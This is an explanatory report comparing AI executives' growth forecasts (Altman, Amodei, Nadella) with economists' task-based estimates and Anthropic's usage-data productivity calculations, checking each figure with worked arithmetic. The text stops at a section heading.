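# What AI lab leaders and lab economists have predicted about AI-driven economic growth

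## 2021 to 2023: Altman's first forecast and OpenAI's study of exposed jobs

Since 2021 the heads of several leading AI companies have said that AI could make economies grow far faster than they do now. Economists at some of these companies have published studies of which jobs AI can help with, how people use it at work and how much time it saves them. The leaders' statements are mostly short and often come without a calculation. The studies are longer and more careful, but some don't estimate a growth rate. Comparing the two takes a little arithmetic and a few terms from economics.

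### Growth rates and productivity

Real GDP growth is the yearly percentage increase in the value of everything an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. In rich countries it is usually about 2%. Because growth compounds, an economy doubles in about 35 years at 2% a year, about 7 years at 10%, and just under 4 years at 20%. After a decade, it is 22% larger at 2% growth, 2.6 times as large at 10%, and 6.2 times as large at 20%. Most economists who study AI argue about differences far smaller than the 8 percentage points between 2% and 10% growth, often tenths of a point.

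An economy can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour. Output per hour worked is called labour productivity. It rises when workers get more equipment or when the economy produces more with the same workers and equipment. Economists call the second kind of gain growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. Many estimates of AI's effect on the economy are estimates of TFP.

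Hulten's rule, named after the economist Charles Hulten, approximates the economy's TFP gain as the cost saving on each task times that task's share of the economy, summed over all tasks. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of the economy and AI cuts its cost by a quarter, the economy becomes 0.5% more productive. The gain happens only once, so if it takes ten years to arrive, it adds 0.05 percentage points to growth in each of those years and nothing after that. Under the rule, a task with a small share of the economy cannot contribute much, however cheap it gets.

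### "Moore's Law for Everything"

On 16 March 2021 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the essay "Moore's Law for Everything". Moore's law is the observation that chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman (2021) expected AI to make ordinary goods cheaper in a similar way by lowering the price of labour, which he described as the main cost at many levels of the supply chain. Once software and robots can do the work, he argued, the price of many kinds of labour "will fall toward zero", and the price of goods will fall with it. For example, if robots build a house on land the owner already has, from materials mined and refined on site with solar power, the house costs little more than renting the robots, and the rent is lower if other robots made them. He also expected smart machines to help people make smarter machines, which would speed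 up the process.

Altman gave a rough timeline in which programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years and do assembly-line work within ten. In the decades after that, they would do almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries.

The essay's dates do not apply to its economic claims. Altman asks readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. If output doubled every two years as a result, the economy would grow about 41% a year. Altman calls this a rallying cry and "something technology can deliver", but he gives no starting date and bases the rate only on an analogy with chips, so it is better read as a hope than a forecast.

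Early in 2022, Altman discussed the essay with two economists, Anton Korinek and William Gale, at a seminar held by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In the transcript, GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Korinek remarks that halving all costs or doubling the economy every two years would be a radical change from present growth rates. Altman did not back away from this, but he put the claim more narrowly, saying that the cost of *intelligence* would halve every two years, or every 18 months. He told the audience that he was not an economist, and that they should take his technological predictions seriously but that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad".

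The narrower claim is much weaker. Cheap intelligence lowers the price of something only to the extent that intelligence is part of its cost. Gale's reply was about the rest of the cost. Under Baumol's cost disease, services whose productivity hardly rises tend to become expensive relative to everything else. A haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago, and Gale expected health care and education, which involve so much human contact, to follow Moore's law more slowly than computing does. He said he was not taking the essay literally, and he thought Altman could claim victory if the productivity of half the economy doubled every four years.

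Even Gale's weaker version would mean enormous growth. Doubling in four years is about 19% a year, and by Hulten's rule, 19% growth in half the economy gives roughly 9.5% for the whole. That pace might not last, because as prices in the fast half fall, people may spend a smaller share of their money there. Haircuts and classroom teaching would then make up a growing share of the total. These are bottleneck tasks, which AI does not speed up and which limit the gain from speeding up the others.

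Much of the essay is about tax. Altman expected power to shift from labour to capital, and thought most people would end up worse off if policy did not adapt. He proposed an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would pay the fund 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of privately held land each year in dollars. The fund would distribute cash and shares to every citizen over 18 each year.

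Altman projects that payment in the essay's only worked calculation. US companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. He assumes both double in ten years, to $160 trillion, then subtracts 15% because the tax itself would depress prices, which leaves $136 trillion. A 2.5% levy would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, though Altman gives the figure as "about $13,500".

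Altman assumes that company and land values will double in ten years, or grow about 7.2% a year, but this is not a forecast of AI-driven economic growth. For companies, he extends a trend, saying that their value has at least doubled each decade on average over the past century. He assumes faster growth than in the past only for land, because he expects AI to make a truly finite asset more desirable. He adds that the payment "could be much higher if AI accelerates growth", so the base case leaves out most of the AI effect. The values are also not adjusted for inflation, and they are asset prices, which can rise faster than output for a long time.

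Altman discusses GDP itself in a remark on phasing in the tax. The full 2.5% rate would apply only once GDP had grown 50% from its level when the law passed. He notes that the economy had taken 13 years to grow 50% to its 2019 level (3.2% a year, which is more than real US growth in that period, so his figure presumably includes inflation). He predicts that "once AI starts to arrive, growth will be extremely rapid", but doesn't give a growth rate. The percentages that he and other company heads have named since then date from 2024 and later.

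### "GPTs are GPTs"

Two years after the essay, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated, task by task, how much of American work large language models could speed up. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth, Daniel Rock, at the University of Pennsylvania. The title is a pun suggesting that generative pre-trained transformers, the models behind ChatGPT, may be general-purpose technologies. Economists use that term for inventions like printing or the steam engine that spread widely, keep improving and lead to further inventions.

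The study used O\*NET, a US government-sponsored database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. It also lists 2,087 broader activities that recur across jobs. For each item, the raters judged whether a worker of average skill, with access to the model, could do it in half the time or less at equal quality. Equal quality meant that whoever received the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose a high threshold partly because they guessed that real time savings would fall short of the raters' estimates.

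Raters put each task in a category based on the answer. E0 (no exposure) covers tasks where the model would not halve the time or would make the result worse. Repairing factory equipment is E0 because most of the work is manual. E1 (direct exposure) covers tasks where a chat window alone is enough to halve the time, such as translating a text or summarising a medium-length document. E2 covers tasks where the model alone would not halve the time but additional software built on it plausibly could. Prescribing allergy medicine is E2 because a doctor still has to make the final decision. Raters marked tasks that needed image tools as E3, which the analysis counted as E2.

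The instructions described a model that could take in only about 2,000 words and knew no facts from the past year. Current models have neither limit, so a fair amount of what the raters put in E2 in 2023 would count as E1 today.

Eloundou and colleagues used these labels to build three measures for each occupation. The lowest, α, is the share of tasks in E1. The highest, ζ, is the share in E1 or E2. The middle one, β, counts E2 tasks at half weight to account for the investment the extra software requires. A job with ten equally weighted tasks, two in E1 and four in E2, scores 20% on α, 40% on β and 60% on ζ.

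Eloundou and colleagues labelled the tasks themselves, along with annotators who had already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. GPT-4 also labelled them, using a slightly different wording of the same rules. The human and GPT-4 labels for direct exposure (E1) agreed about 81% of the time. That is not far above the roughly 75% expected from random labelling, since each set put only about one task in seven in E1. The correlation between the two sets was just 0.22 for direct exposure and 0.65 for the broad measure, ζ. The researchers treat neither set as the truth and use the human labels for their main results.

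| Measure | What it counts | Average share of tasks (human labels / GPT-4 labels) | Workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | E1 | 15% / 14% | 3% |
| β | E1 plus half of E2 | 31% / 35% | 19% |
| ζ | E1 plus E2 | 47% / 56% | 49% |

The headline results use β. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half. "Half" is not quite literal, since a job in which every task needs extra software scores exactly 50% under the half weight. In the last column, the share of workers ranges from 3% to 49%, depending on how much weight is given to software that did not yet exist. In the version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in *Science* in 2024, the corresponding range for jobs is 1.8% to just over 46%.

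Exposure rose with pay and education. Occupations that normally require a bachelor's degree averaged 47% on β by the human labels, against 10% for those with no formal educational requirement. Translators, survey researchers and writers scored near the top, while 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and short-order cooks, had no exposed tasks by any measure. Eloundou and colleagues also found little relation between an industry's exposure and its productivity growth since 2012. This bears on Gale's worry about cost disease. If AI helped only the industries where productivity was already growing fast, the slow ones would increasingly hold back total growth, but hospitals, one of the slow industries, were among the highly exposed.

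The authors acknowledge that their annotators knew language models well but were unfamiliar with most of the occupations. They also say it is unclear how fully a job can be described by its listed tasks, and that if it can't be, the exposure analysis "would largely be invalidated". The data cover only the United States.

Exposure measures how many of a job's tasks AI could speed up substantially. Exposure does not mean that the job will disappear, and the measure does not separate automation (AI doing the task in a person's place) from augmentation (AI helping the person do it). It also does not record whether anyone uses the tool, which Anthropic began to measure only in 2025. Eloundou and colleagues state that they make no predictions about when such models will be developed or adopted, and that their assessment leaves out total factor productivity (TFP) and capital. So the paper contains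 no growth forecast, and its "80% of workers" figure is not an estimate of how much the economy will grow or when.

### From exposed tasks to a growth rate

Someone outside the AI companies took that further step. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, circulated a draft in April 2024 that the journal *Economic Policy* later published. In essence, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, feeds exposure data into Hulten's rule. The gain in TFP over ten years is the product of four numbers:

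exposed share of GDP × share of that worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour share

The first number, 19.9%, is the share of GDP that exposed tasks make up. It is based on the exposure study, and its closeness to the 19% of workers above is a coincidence. The second, 23%, is the share of the exposed work on which AI would pay for itself. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy. AI saves 27% of labour costs on those tasks. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so the calculation also includes a labour share (the part of income that goes to workers) of 0.57. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% and by 0.57 gives 0.7%.

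That is a total of 0.7% over ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the draft, says that 0.71 percentage points a year would have been a plausible estimate, but stresses that Acemoglu meant 0.71% for the whole decade, or 0.07 points a year. An economy growing at 2% a year would instead grow at 2.07%. In Fortune (2024) that August, Acemoglu lowered the ten-year figure to 0.66%.

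Acemoglu defended his low estimate by arguing that the experiments showing large savings mostly tested tasks that AI learns easily. Much other work depends on context and has no objective measure of success for AI to learn from, and correcting for this brought the draft's estimate below 0.55%. In Fortune, he gave the example of doctors, whom AI could help with diagnosis, but only if models became much more reliable than they were then.

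The 23% alone cuts the result by more than three quarters. It comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, in which Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that exposure measures cannot predict the pace of automation because they ignore what a system costs to build. They studied only computer vision, for which cost data are better, and modelled each firm's decision whether to automate. For example, in a bakery with five bakers each earning $48,000, checking ingredients by eye is about 6% of the job. A camera system could therefore save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and run. The researchers found that in US businesses outside farming, the tasks worth automating "at today's costs" accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks.

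Acemoglu therefore took the 23% figure, estimated for computer vision at the prices of the time, and applied it to language models over the following decade. Using a vision estimate for language models has some support. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, the two are similar enough to have similar economic effects, and costs stay high because of the "last mile", the work of fitting a general system to one firm's business. The exposure study is consistent with this, since most of its exposed tasks needed extra software. Keeping the share fixed for a decade is much harder to defend. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, point out that this amounts to assuming no cost-saving progress in AI for ten years. If costs fall by 22% a year, the recent trend for computing, the share worth automating reaches about 50% within the decade. If they halve every year, it reaches about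 80%.

Aghion and Bunel then ran the same formula with inputs of their own:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Added to yearly growth | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The second result is nearly ten times the first, and falling costs explain only part of the gap. Raising the 23% to 50% and changing nothing else increases the ten-year gain from 0.7% to 1.5%. Tripling the exposed share has the largest effect, but Aghion and Bunel have weaker evidence for it. Their 60% comes from a study that matched AI to human abilities instead of tasks, and they assume that this share of tasks is close to the share of GDP. Their cost saving is higher because they include an experiment in which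 programmers became 56% more productive, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was too narrow. Depending on which published inputs they choose, Aghion and Bunel can get anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

As a check, they also looked at earlier technologies. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched that of digital technology in the United States around 2000. Labour productivity includes the effect of new equipment, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the 0.68, but they make Acemoglu's 0.07 look very low. Haskel and Corrado, who call the multiplication method "task accounting", cite an even wider range of projections by other economists, from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year for labour productivity growth.

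None of these estimates is close to 10% annual growth, and the method can barely produce that figure even with the most extreme inputs. If every task in the economy were exposed, automating all of them were profitable, and AI cut labour costs to zero, the formula would give a gain of 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. Hulten's rule is only reliable for small changes and understates one this large. If costs fell by 57%, the same spending would produce 2.3 times as much, which is growth of about 8.8% a year. Ordinary growth of 2% would bring the total to around 11%, but only if all labour were free by the end of the ten years. Anyone who expects 10% growth sooner, or while people still earn wages for much of the work, must therefore be counting on something outside the formula, most likely AI's effect on research. Aghion and Bunel note that AI may also automate the production of new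 ideas, which would raise the growth rate permanently, whereas cheaper tasks raise it only until the whole economy has adopted AI. They consider the size of that effect too uncertain to estimate and leave it out of their figures.

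## 2024 to 2026: the growth rates named by Amodei, Altman and Nadella

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects much of AI's benefit to come from faster research, which Aghion and Bunel left out of their estimates. He has also named growth rates of 10% to 20% a year.

### "Machines of Loving Grace"

Amodei gave the first of these rates in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes what the world might look like five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He thought it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, so his growth figures apply to the years after its arrival rather than to specific calendar years.

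Amodei's figure is growth of 20% a year in the developing world. Half would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of technologies that AI had helped to develop, including medical ones. He calls this "a dream scenario" and "perhaps a goal to aim for", and says it won't happen by default. He says he is hopeful but not confident.

The reasoning starts from a standard idea in economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots adds little. The marginal return to pilots is then low. Amodei suggests asking the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He lists five things that can limit the return:

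- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent forecaster could predict them only slightly better.
- Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do.
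- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on the energy a computation needs.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. The limits resemble the bottleneck tasks that economists worry about.

Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence in biology are high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, and often years later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but nobody repurposed it for another 25 years. Amodei concludes that more talent could speed up such discoveries tenfold or more. He is less sure about economic growth, because an economy is very complex and full of human constraints,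 including corruption. He doubts that even powerful AI could centrally plan an economy, or that governments should let it try. He doesn't weight the five factors, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

Amodei bases the rate on the history of East Asia, where several economies grew about 10% a year after inflation in the last decades of the 20th century. He credits planners who made a few important decisions well, such as promoting exports, and finds it plausible that AI advisers could match or beat them. The spread of new technology would supply the other 10%. This probably counts some growth twice. Good policy worked so well in East Asia largely because it let those countries adopt machines and methods that richer countries already had, so the first 10% already includes a lot of growth from spreading technology. The second 10% would have to come from technology that is new to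 everyone.

Amodei's timeline is also optimistic. He writes that 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per head in five to ten years. He puts the region's GDP per head at about $2,000. China's is about $13,000, or 6.5 times as much. At 20% a year an economy grows 2.5-fold in five years and 6.2-fold in ten, so catching up would take slightly more than ten years. Doing it in five would require 45% a year. The region's population also grows by roughly 2.5% a year, which would reduce growth per head to about 17% and extend the catch-up to nearly 12 years.

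Amodei adds that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake the current US level, which he gives as about $75,000 per person. With 20% annual growth for ten years, only a country that starts above $12,000 would reach that level. China would just reach it. India, which starts at around $3,000, would end up below $20,000.

### From poor countries to the whole economy

Amodei later stopped limiting the figure to the developing world. In a 2025 interview with Axios, he described a possible future in which "the economy grows at 10% a year", cancer is cured, the budget is balanced and 20% of people have no job. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that his earlier essay had suggested that "a 10–20% sustained annual GDP growth rate may be possible". In that earlier essay, 10% was the rate East Asian economies had recorded and 20% was the dream scenario, both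 for developing countries. *The Adolescence of Technology* combines them into one range without specifying an economy.

He repeated the range a month later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) discuss a slightly narrower range of 10–15% as a claim about advanced economies, linking to a New York Times interview from the same week.

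The East Asian precedent doesn't carry over to rich countries. A poor country can grow at 10% by copying what rich countries already do, but rich countries would need to make new discoveries much faster. In the January essay, Amodei expects AI to speed up progress in scientific research, medicine, manufacturing, supply chains and finance, and considers much faster growth "almost guaranteed" as a result. Progress in these areas can raise growth, but he doesn't estimate by how much, so his argument supports 5% about as well as it supports 15%.

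Moll and Imas suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for growth, which would still be about twice the usual rate, and call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but expect "long and variable lags" before it shows up in GDP.

Amodei accepts that there are lags but expects them to be much shorter. He told Patel that large companies adopt even a good product many months later than start-ups do, because lawyers and security teams have to approve it and managers have to explain it to their staff. He could imagine a gap of one or two years, or five at the very most, between powerful AI and trillions of dollars in revenue. He found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach the trillions before 2030.

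Even revenue of $3 trillion would not amount to 10% growth on its own, because it is about 3% of a world economy of some $100 trillion. If it built up over four years, it would add less than a percentage point a year. Most of the extra growth would have to come from what companies can newly produce by using AI. Some of the benefits wouldn't count towards GDP, which includes only what people pay for things. Amodei's main example is curing every disease, and he expects much of its value to be consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it.

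Amodei also used the 10–20% range in the interview as a ceiling on how fast computing capacity can keep growing. Patel had asked how AI companies could make a profit if each new model costs far more to train than the last. Amodei replied that this escalation has to end because the industry's computing capacity was roughly tripling every year, and no economy grows that fast. If computing came to dominate the economy, its growth would have to slow to the economy's own rate. He guessed that the industry might have 300 gigawatts of capacity by 2029, at $10–15 billion a year for each gigawatt, or $3–4.5 trillion a year in total. Three more triplings would take annual spending to around $100 trillion by 2032, the size of the world economy today. If the world economy grew 20% a year, computing would reach that limit only a year or two later. The argument therefore works just as well at 2% growth,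 and it is not evidence that 10–20% growth will happen.

Amodei also worries about where the growth would occur. He told Patel that the rate could be 50% in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it, and close to today's rate elsewhere, which he called "a pretty messed up world". He had raised the same fear at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to *Read With Me*, Chiang's notes on that session, he described a separate economy of about 10 million people.

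A national growth rate could hide such a split. Suppose a region that produces 4% of US output grows at 50% a year while the rest of the country grows at 2%. National growth is just under 4% in the first year. By the sixth year it is nearly 13%, well inside Amodei's range, even though the rest of the country is still growing at 2%.

Amodei's most recent long essay on policy, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), gives no growth rate in its section on the economy. He wrote that powerful AI could bring "extremely rapid and robust economic growth", and that AI's ability to build better AI might speed it up further. Most of the section is about the risk of getting stuck with "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". Governments usually treat growth as fragile and weigh redistribution against it, but Amodei suspects that growth will become the easy part.

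### Nadella's benchmark

In February 2025, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, named 10% growth as a benchmark for AI, not as a prediction. In *Satya Nadella*, Patel asked him what Microsoft would do with all its AI if its $13 billion of yearly AI revenue grew tenfold. Nadella answered that GDP growth had to come first, and that if AI was like the Industrial Revolution, it should produce similar growth. He dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work) as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%."

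A moment earlier he had said "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%." The benchmark seems to be 10% for the world and 5% for rich countries, though he explicitly adjusts only the second for inflation. Rich countries produce roughly 60% of world output at market exchange rates. If they grew at 5% and the world at 10%, the other countries would have to grow at about 17.5%, which is not far below Amodei's dream scenario. The benchmark for rich countries is much easier to meet. Moll and Imas reject double-digit growth, but their baseline forecast of 4–5% would come close to meeting it.

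Nadella also said the developed world was growing at 2%, and suggested that after inflation the figure might be zero. That is wrong, because the usual 2% figure is already adjusted for inflation. Fortune (2026) puts US growth after inflation at around 2.2% a year over the previous five years. Rich countries would therefore need to somewhat more than double their growth to reach his 5%, which is a much smaller increase than going from zero to 5%.

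If the world met the benchmark of 10% growth, it would be hard to argue that nothing important had happened. Slower growth would be much weaker evidence that AI was unimportant, because if Moll and Imas are right, AI could outperform people at most tasks for a decade before growth came anywhere near 10%.

Patel asked whether Microsoft should be spending $800 billion instead of $80 billion if it believed in the number, since an extra 10% of a $100 trillion world economy is $10 trillion a year. "That is correct," Nadella replied, but he added that supply and demand have to match at some point. He treats what customers pay to use the models as a limit on how fast to build. Patel pointed out that the railway builders of the Industrial Revolution hadn't waited for ticket sales. Nadella answered that many of them had lost a lot of money. He expected too much building this time as well, and said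 he looked forward to renting some of the spare capacity cheaply in 2027 and 2028.

Such caution makes sense for somebody who sees 10% growth as the standard that AI still has to meet, but it is hard to justify for somebody who thinks that growth is likely within a few years.

### Altman's essays and Musk's endorsement

Altman has published three essays on AI's future since September 2024, and none gives a growth rate. In "The Intelligence Age" he writes that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away and promises great prosperity. In "The Gentle Singularity", from June 2025, he returns to the self-building robots of his 2021 essay and argues that progress will be much faster once the first million humanoid robots can run the supply chain that makes more of them. He expects the world to get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before.

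Altman's "Three Observations" (February 2025) comes closest to an economic argument. He writes that the economic growth ahead looks astonishing, and reports that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, much faster than the halving he had expected in 2022. Gale's objection about a product's other costs still applies.

Altman's other two observations concern investment. He holds that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each equal step up in intelligence takes several times the resources of the last. He also claims that the social and economic value of each step rises faster than exponentially. If both are true, it pays to keep multiplying the investment. The argument depends mainly on the second claim, for which Altman offers no measurement. That claim also relates value to intelligence rather than time, so it can't be converted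 into a yearly growth rate.

Moll and Imas report that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to include "economic doublings" in their picture of the 2030s, and that Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, publicly agreed. Moll and Imas interpret this as 100% growth a year, but it is unclear from the words they quote how often the economy would double. One doubling over the decade requires growth of about 7% a year, and two require about 15%, the rate in the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

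### "Talking your book"

All of these executives profit if investors and customers believe that AI will transform the economy. Quartz wrote that Amodei had delivered his January 2026 warning "from a podium built out of venture capital". A Chinese news report, 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), said that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark made a forecast at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in October 2026. He said US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI kept improving, up from just over $30 trillion. That is real growth of nearly 10% a year if the figure excludes inflation, and less if it doesn't. Clark's forecast is open to similar criticism because Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion.

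Amodei had acknowledged this conflict of interest himself in 2024, though that doesn't remove it. He wrote that it is "bad for your soul" to do too much of what traders call "talking your book", which means promoting an investment you already hold. He added that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise their own technology. He gave this as one reason why Anthropic had said relatively little about AI's benefits.

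Amodei's growth figures usually come with bad news, which suggests they are not purely a sales pitch. He pairs 10% growth with mass unemployment, calls for more progressive taxes, and has suggested taxing AI companies or capital gains to support people who lose their jobs. This evidence is limited, though, because warning that a product could upend the labour market also advertises how powerful the product is.

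Amodei's spending decisions at Anthropic are better evidence of what he believes. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, and he told Patel that if he bought computing capacity on the assumption that this would continue, a shortfall of a fifth could bankrupt the company. He was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly it would bring in money, so he bought less capacity. That makes it more likely that he sincerely thinks very fast growth is possible and is sincerely uncertain about it.

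Sincerity doesn't make the figure accurate, however. Anyone can check a calculation, whoever paid for it, as they could with Altman's 2021 projection of his tax fund. Amodei's 10–20% has no calculation behind it, so accepting it means trusting his judgement, and his financial interest is a good reason to be careful about that.

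## 2025 to early 2026: Anthropic's usage data and productivity estimates

Amodei gives no calculation for his growth rates, but researchers at his company, Anthropic, have published calculations based on records of what people ask Claude, its AI model, to do. In November 2025 they estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. Two months later they lowered the estimate to 1.0 to 1.2 points to account for tasks that AI fails at.

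### The Anthropic Economic Index

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published summaries of those records as the Anthropic Economic Index. To protect users' privacy, Claude rather than a person reads and labels the sampled conversations, and the researchers work only with totals for groups of at least 15 conversations.

One label matches each conversation to a task in O\*NET, the US database that the "GPTs are GPTs" study also used. The most common task is correcting errors in software. Another label records how the user and Claude divided the work. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little discussion, such as translating a document, or only sends the result back for changes. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user and Claude develop a draft together, or if the user wants an explanation or comments on their own work.

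The first report covered Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, at the start of 2025. A year later, in *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) reported that 56% of those conversations were augmentation and 41% were automation. In 36% of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, and in about 4%, for at least three quarters. These are tasks that people had brought to Claude, unlike the exposed tasks that Eloundou and colleagues counted.

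The number of tasks AI reaches matters a great deal for growth. By November 2025, the share of occupations with at least a quarter of their tasks in Anthropic's usage data had risen from 36% to 49%. The share then stalled, and Anthropic (2026) found in *Learning curves*, which covers a week in February 2026, that almost all the tasks had appeared in earlier samples. The 49% is also a generous count, because a task is included if it appears in as few as 15 conversations per million.

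The automated share of Claude.ai conversations rose to 49% in August 2025 and fell back to 45% in November. Companies that build Claude into their own software delegate more, and about three quarters of their requests that month were automation. Newer products also encourage delegation. According to Anthropic's newest report, which covers usage up to early June 2026, a typical chat that produces a blog post takes 13 exchanges, while a typical session in the programming tool Claude Code takes one human prompt. Someone who delegates a whole task can do other work in the meantime, so this could raise the gain per task if the result is usable.

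People who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than newer users, after Anthropic adjusted for task, model and country. If practice caused the difference, productivity could grow for a while without better models. But the difference may instead exist because people who got little out of Claude stopped using it within six months.

None of this measures output. The Index covers only Claude, so it excludes use of other companies' models, and it doesn't track what happens after a chat, including whether anyone used the answer. Anthropic values a task at the hourly wage of the people who normally do it, about $48 on average in February 2026, which reflects the cost of the labour rather than the value of the result. In November 2025, only 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work, while 19% were for coursework and 35% for personal purposes.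 Anthropic's category for teaching tasks consists largely of help with coursework, which saves students' time but not necessarily teachers' time.

In Anthropic's 2026 user survey, which it linked to usage data from about 9,700 people, 86% reported working faster with AI and 69% reported better work. The respondents were regular Claude users, though, and about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, which account for 4% of US employment.

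### From 100,000 conversations to 1.8 points

For the first growth estimate, Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 Claude.ai conversations took users with its help, and how long they would take a competent professional with the right skills, information and tools but no AI. Claude's estimates averaged 1.4 hours per task without AI, and the average time saving was about 80%. Savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

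Each task then needed a weight. Claude estimated how workers in each occupation divide their time among its O\*NET tasks, for example that programmers spend 23% of theirs writing and maintaining code. Tamkin and McCrory multiplied that by the occupation's share of all US wages. They assigned no gain to tasks that did not appear in their sample, and added up the rest by Hulten's rule:

labour productivity gain = sum over tasks of (share of US wages × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))

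For small savings, the natural logarithm (ln) of the speed-up is close to the fraction of time saved, but for large savings it is much higher. An 80% saving is a fivefold speed-up, and ln 5 is 1.61, about twice 0.80. The sum comes to about 18% over ten years, or 1.8 percentage points a year. This implies that the tasks in the sample make up about 11% of US wages, because 0.11 × 1.61 is about 0.18.

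Multiplying the estimated gain in labour productivity growth by a labour share of 0.6 gives 1.1 points a year for TFP, and extra equipment accounts for the rest of the gain. US labour productivity has grown 1.8% a year since 2019, so the estimated gain would double that rate. It would also raise GDP growth from 2% to just under 4%, still far below Amodei's 10–20%.

Tamkin and McCrory present this as an exercise, not a prediction. They assume that:

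- AI models, and people's skill at using them, stay as they were in late 2025 for ten years.
- Everyone in the United States who does one of these tasks uses AI for it by the end of the decade.
- The conversations are typical. If Claude saves 87% of the time on the memos that people bring to it, it would save 87% on all memos.
- Users spend no more time on the task after the chat ends. Claude did try to allow for reviewing and trying out its suggestions, but it had only the transcript to go on.
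- Claude's work is as good as a professional's.

The first assumption probably makes the estimate too low, and the others probably make it too high. The third looks especially doubtful, because people tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. The calculation also leaves out faster scientific research, the main basis for Amodei's figure, so it cannot refute that figure.

### Can Claude estimate how long work takes?

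In one test of the time estimates, Tamkin and McCrory reworded the question, for example by asking about a "skilled professional" instead of an "employee with appropriate skills", and compared the answers for 1,800 conversations. The answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, so the wording hardly mattered.

The harder test used 1,000 real programming tasks for which developers had recorded both an estimate and the actual time. Claude saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' estimates. Rank correlation measures only whether longer tasks got longer estimates. On a measure that also reflects the size of the differences, Claude did clearly worse, scoring 0.46 to the developers' 0.67. It overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones, and guessed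 too high overall.

These results support using Claude to rank tasks by length, but the growth estimate depends on the actual number of minutes. If Claude had estimated every unaided time at twice its true value, both correlations would be the same, but the real speed-up would be 2.5-fold instead of fivefold, and the growth estimate would fall from 1.8 points to about 1.0. The programming test also checked only the estimates of time without AI. Tamkin and McCrory had no real-world data to check the estimates of time spent with Claude.

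### Why Acemoglu's answer is so much lower

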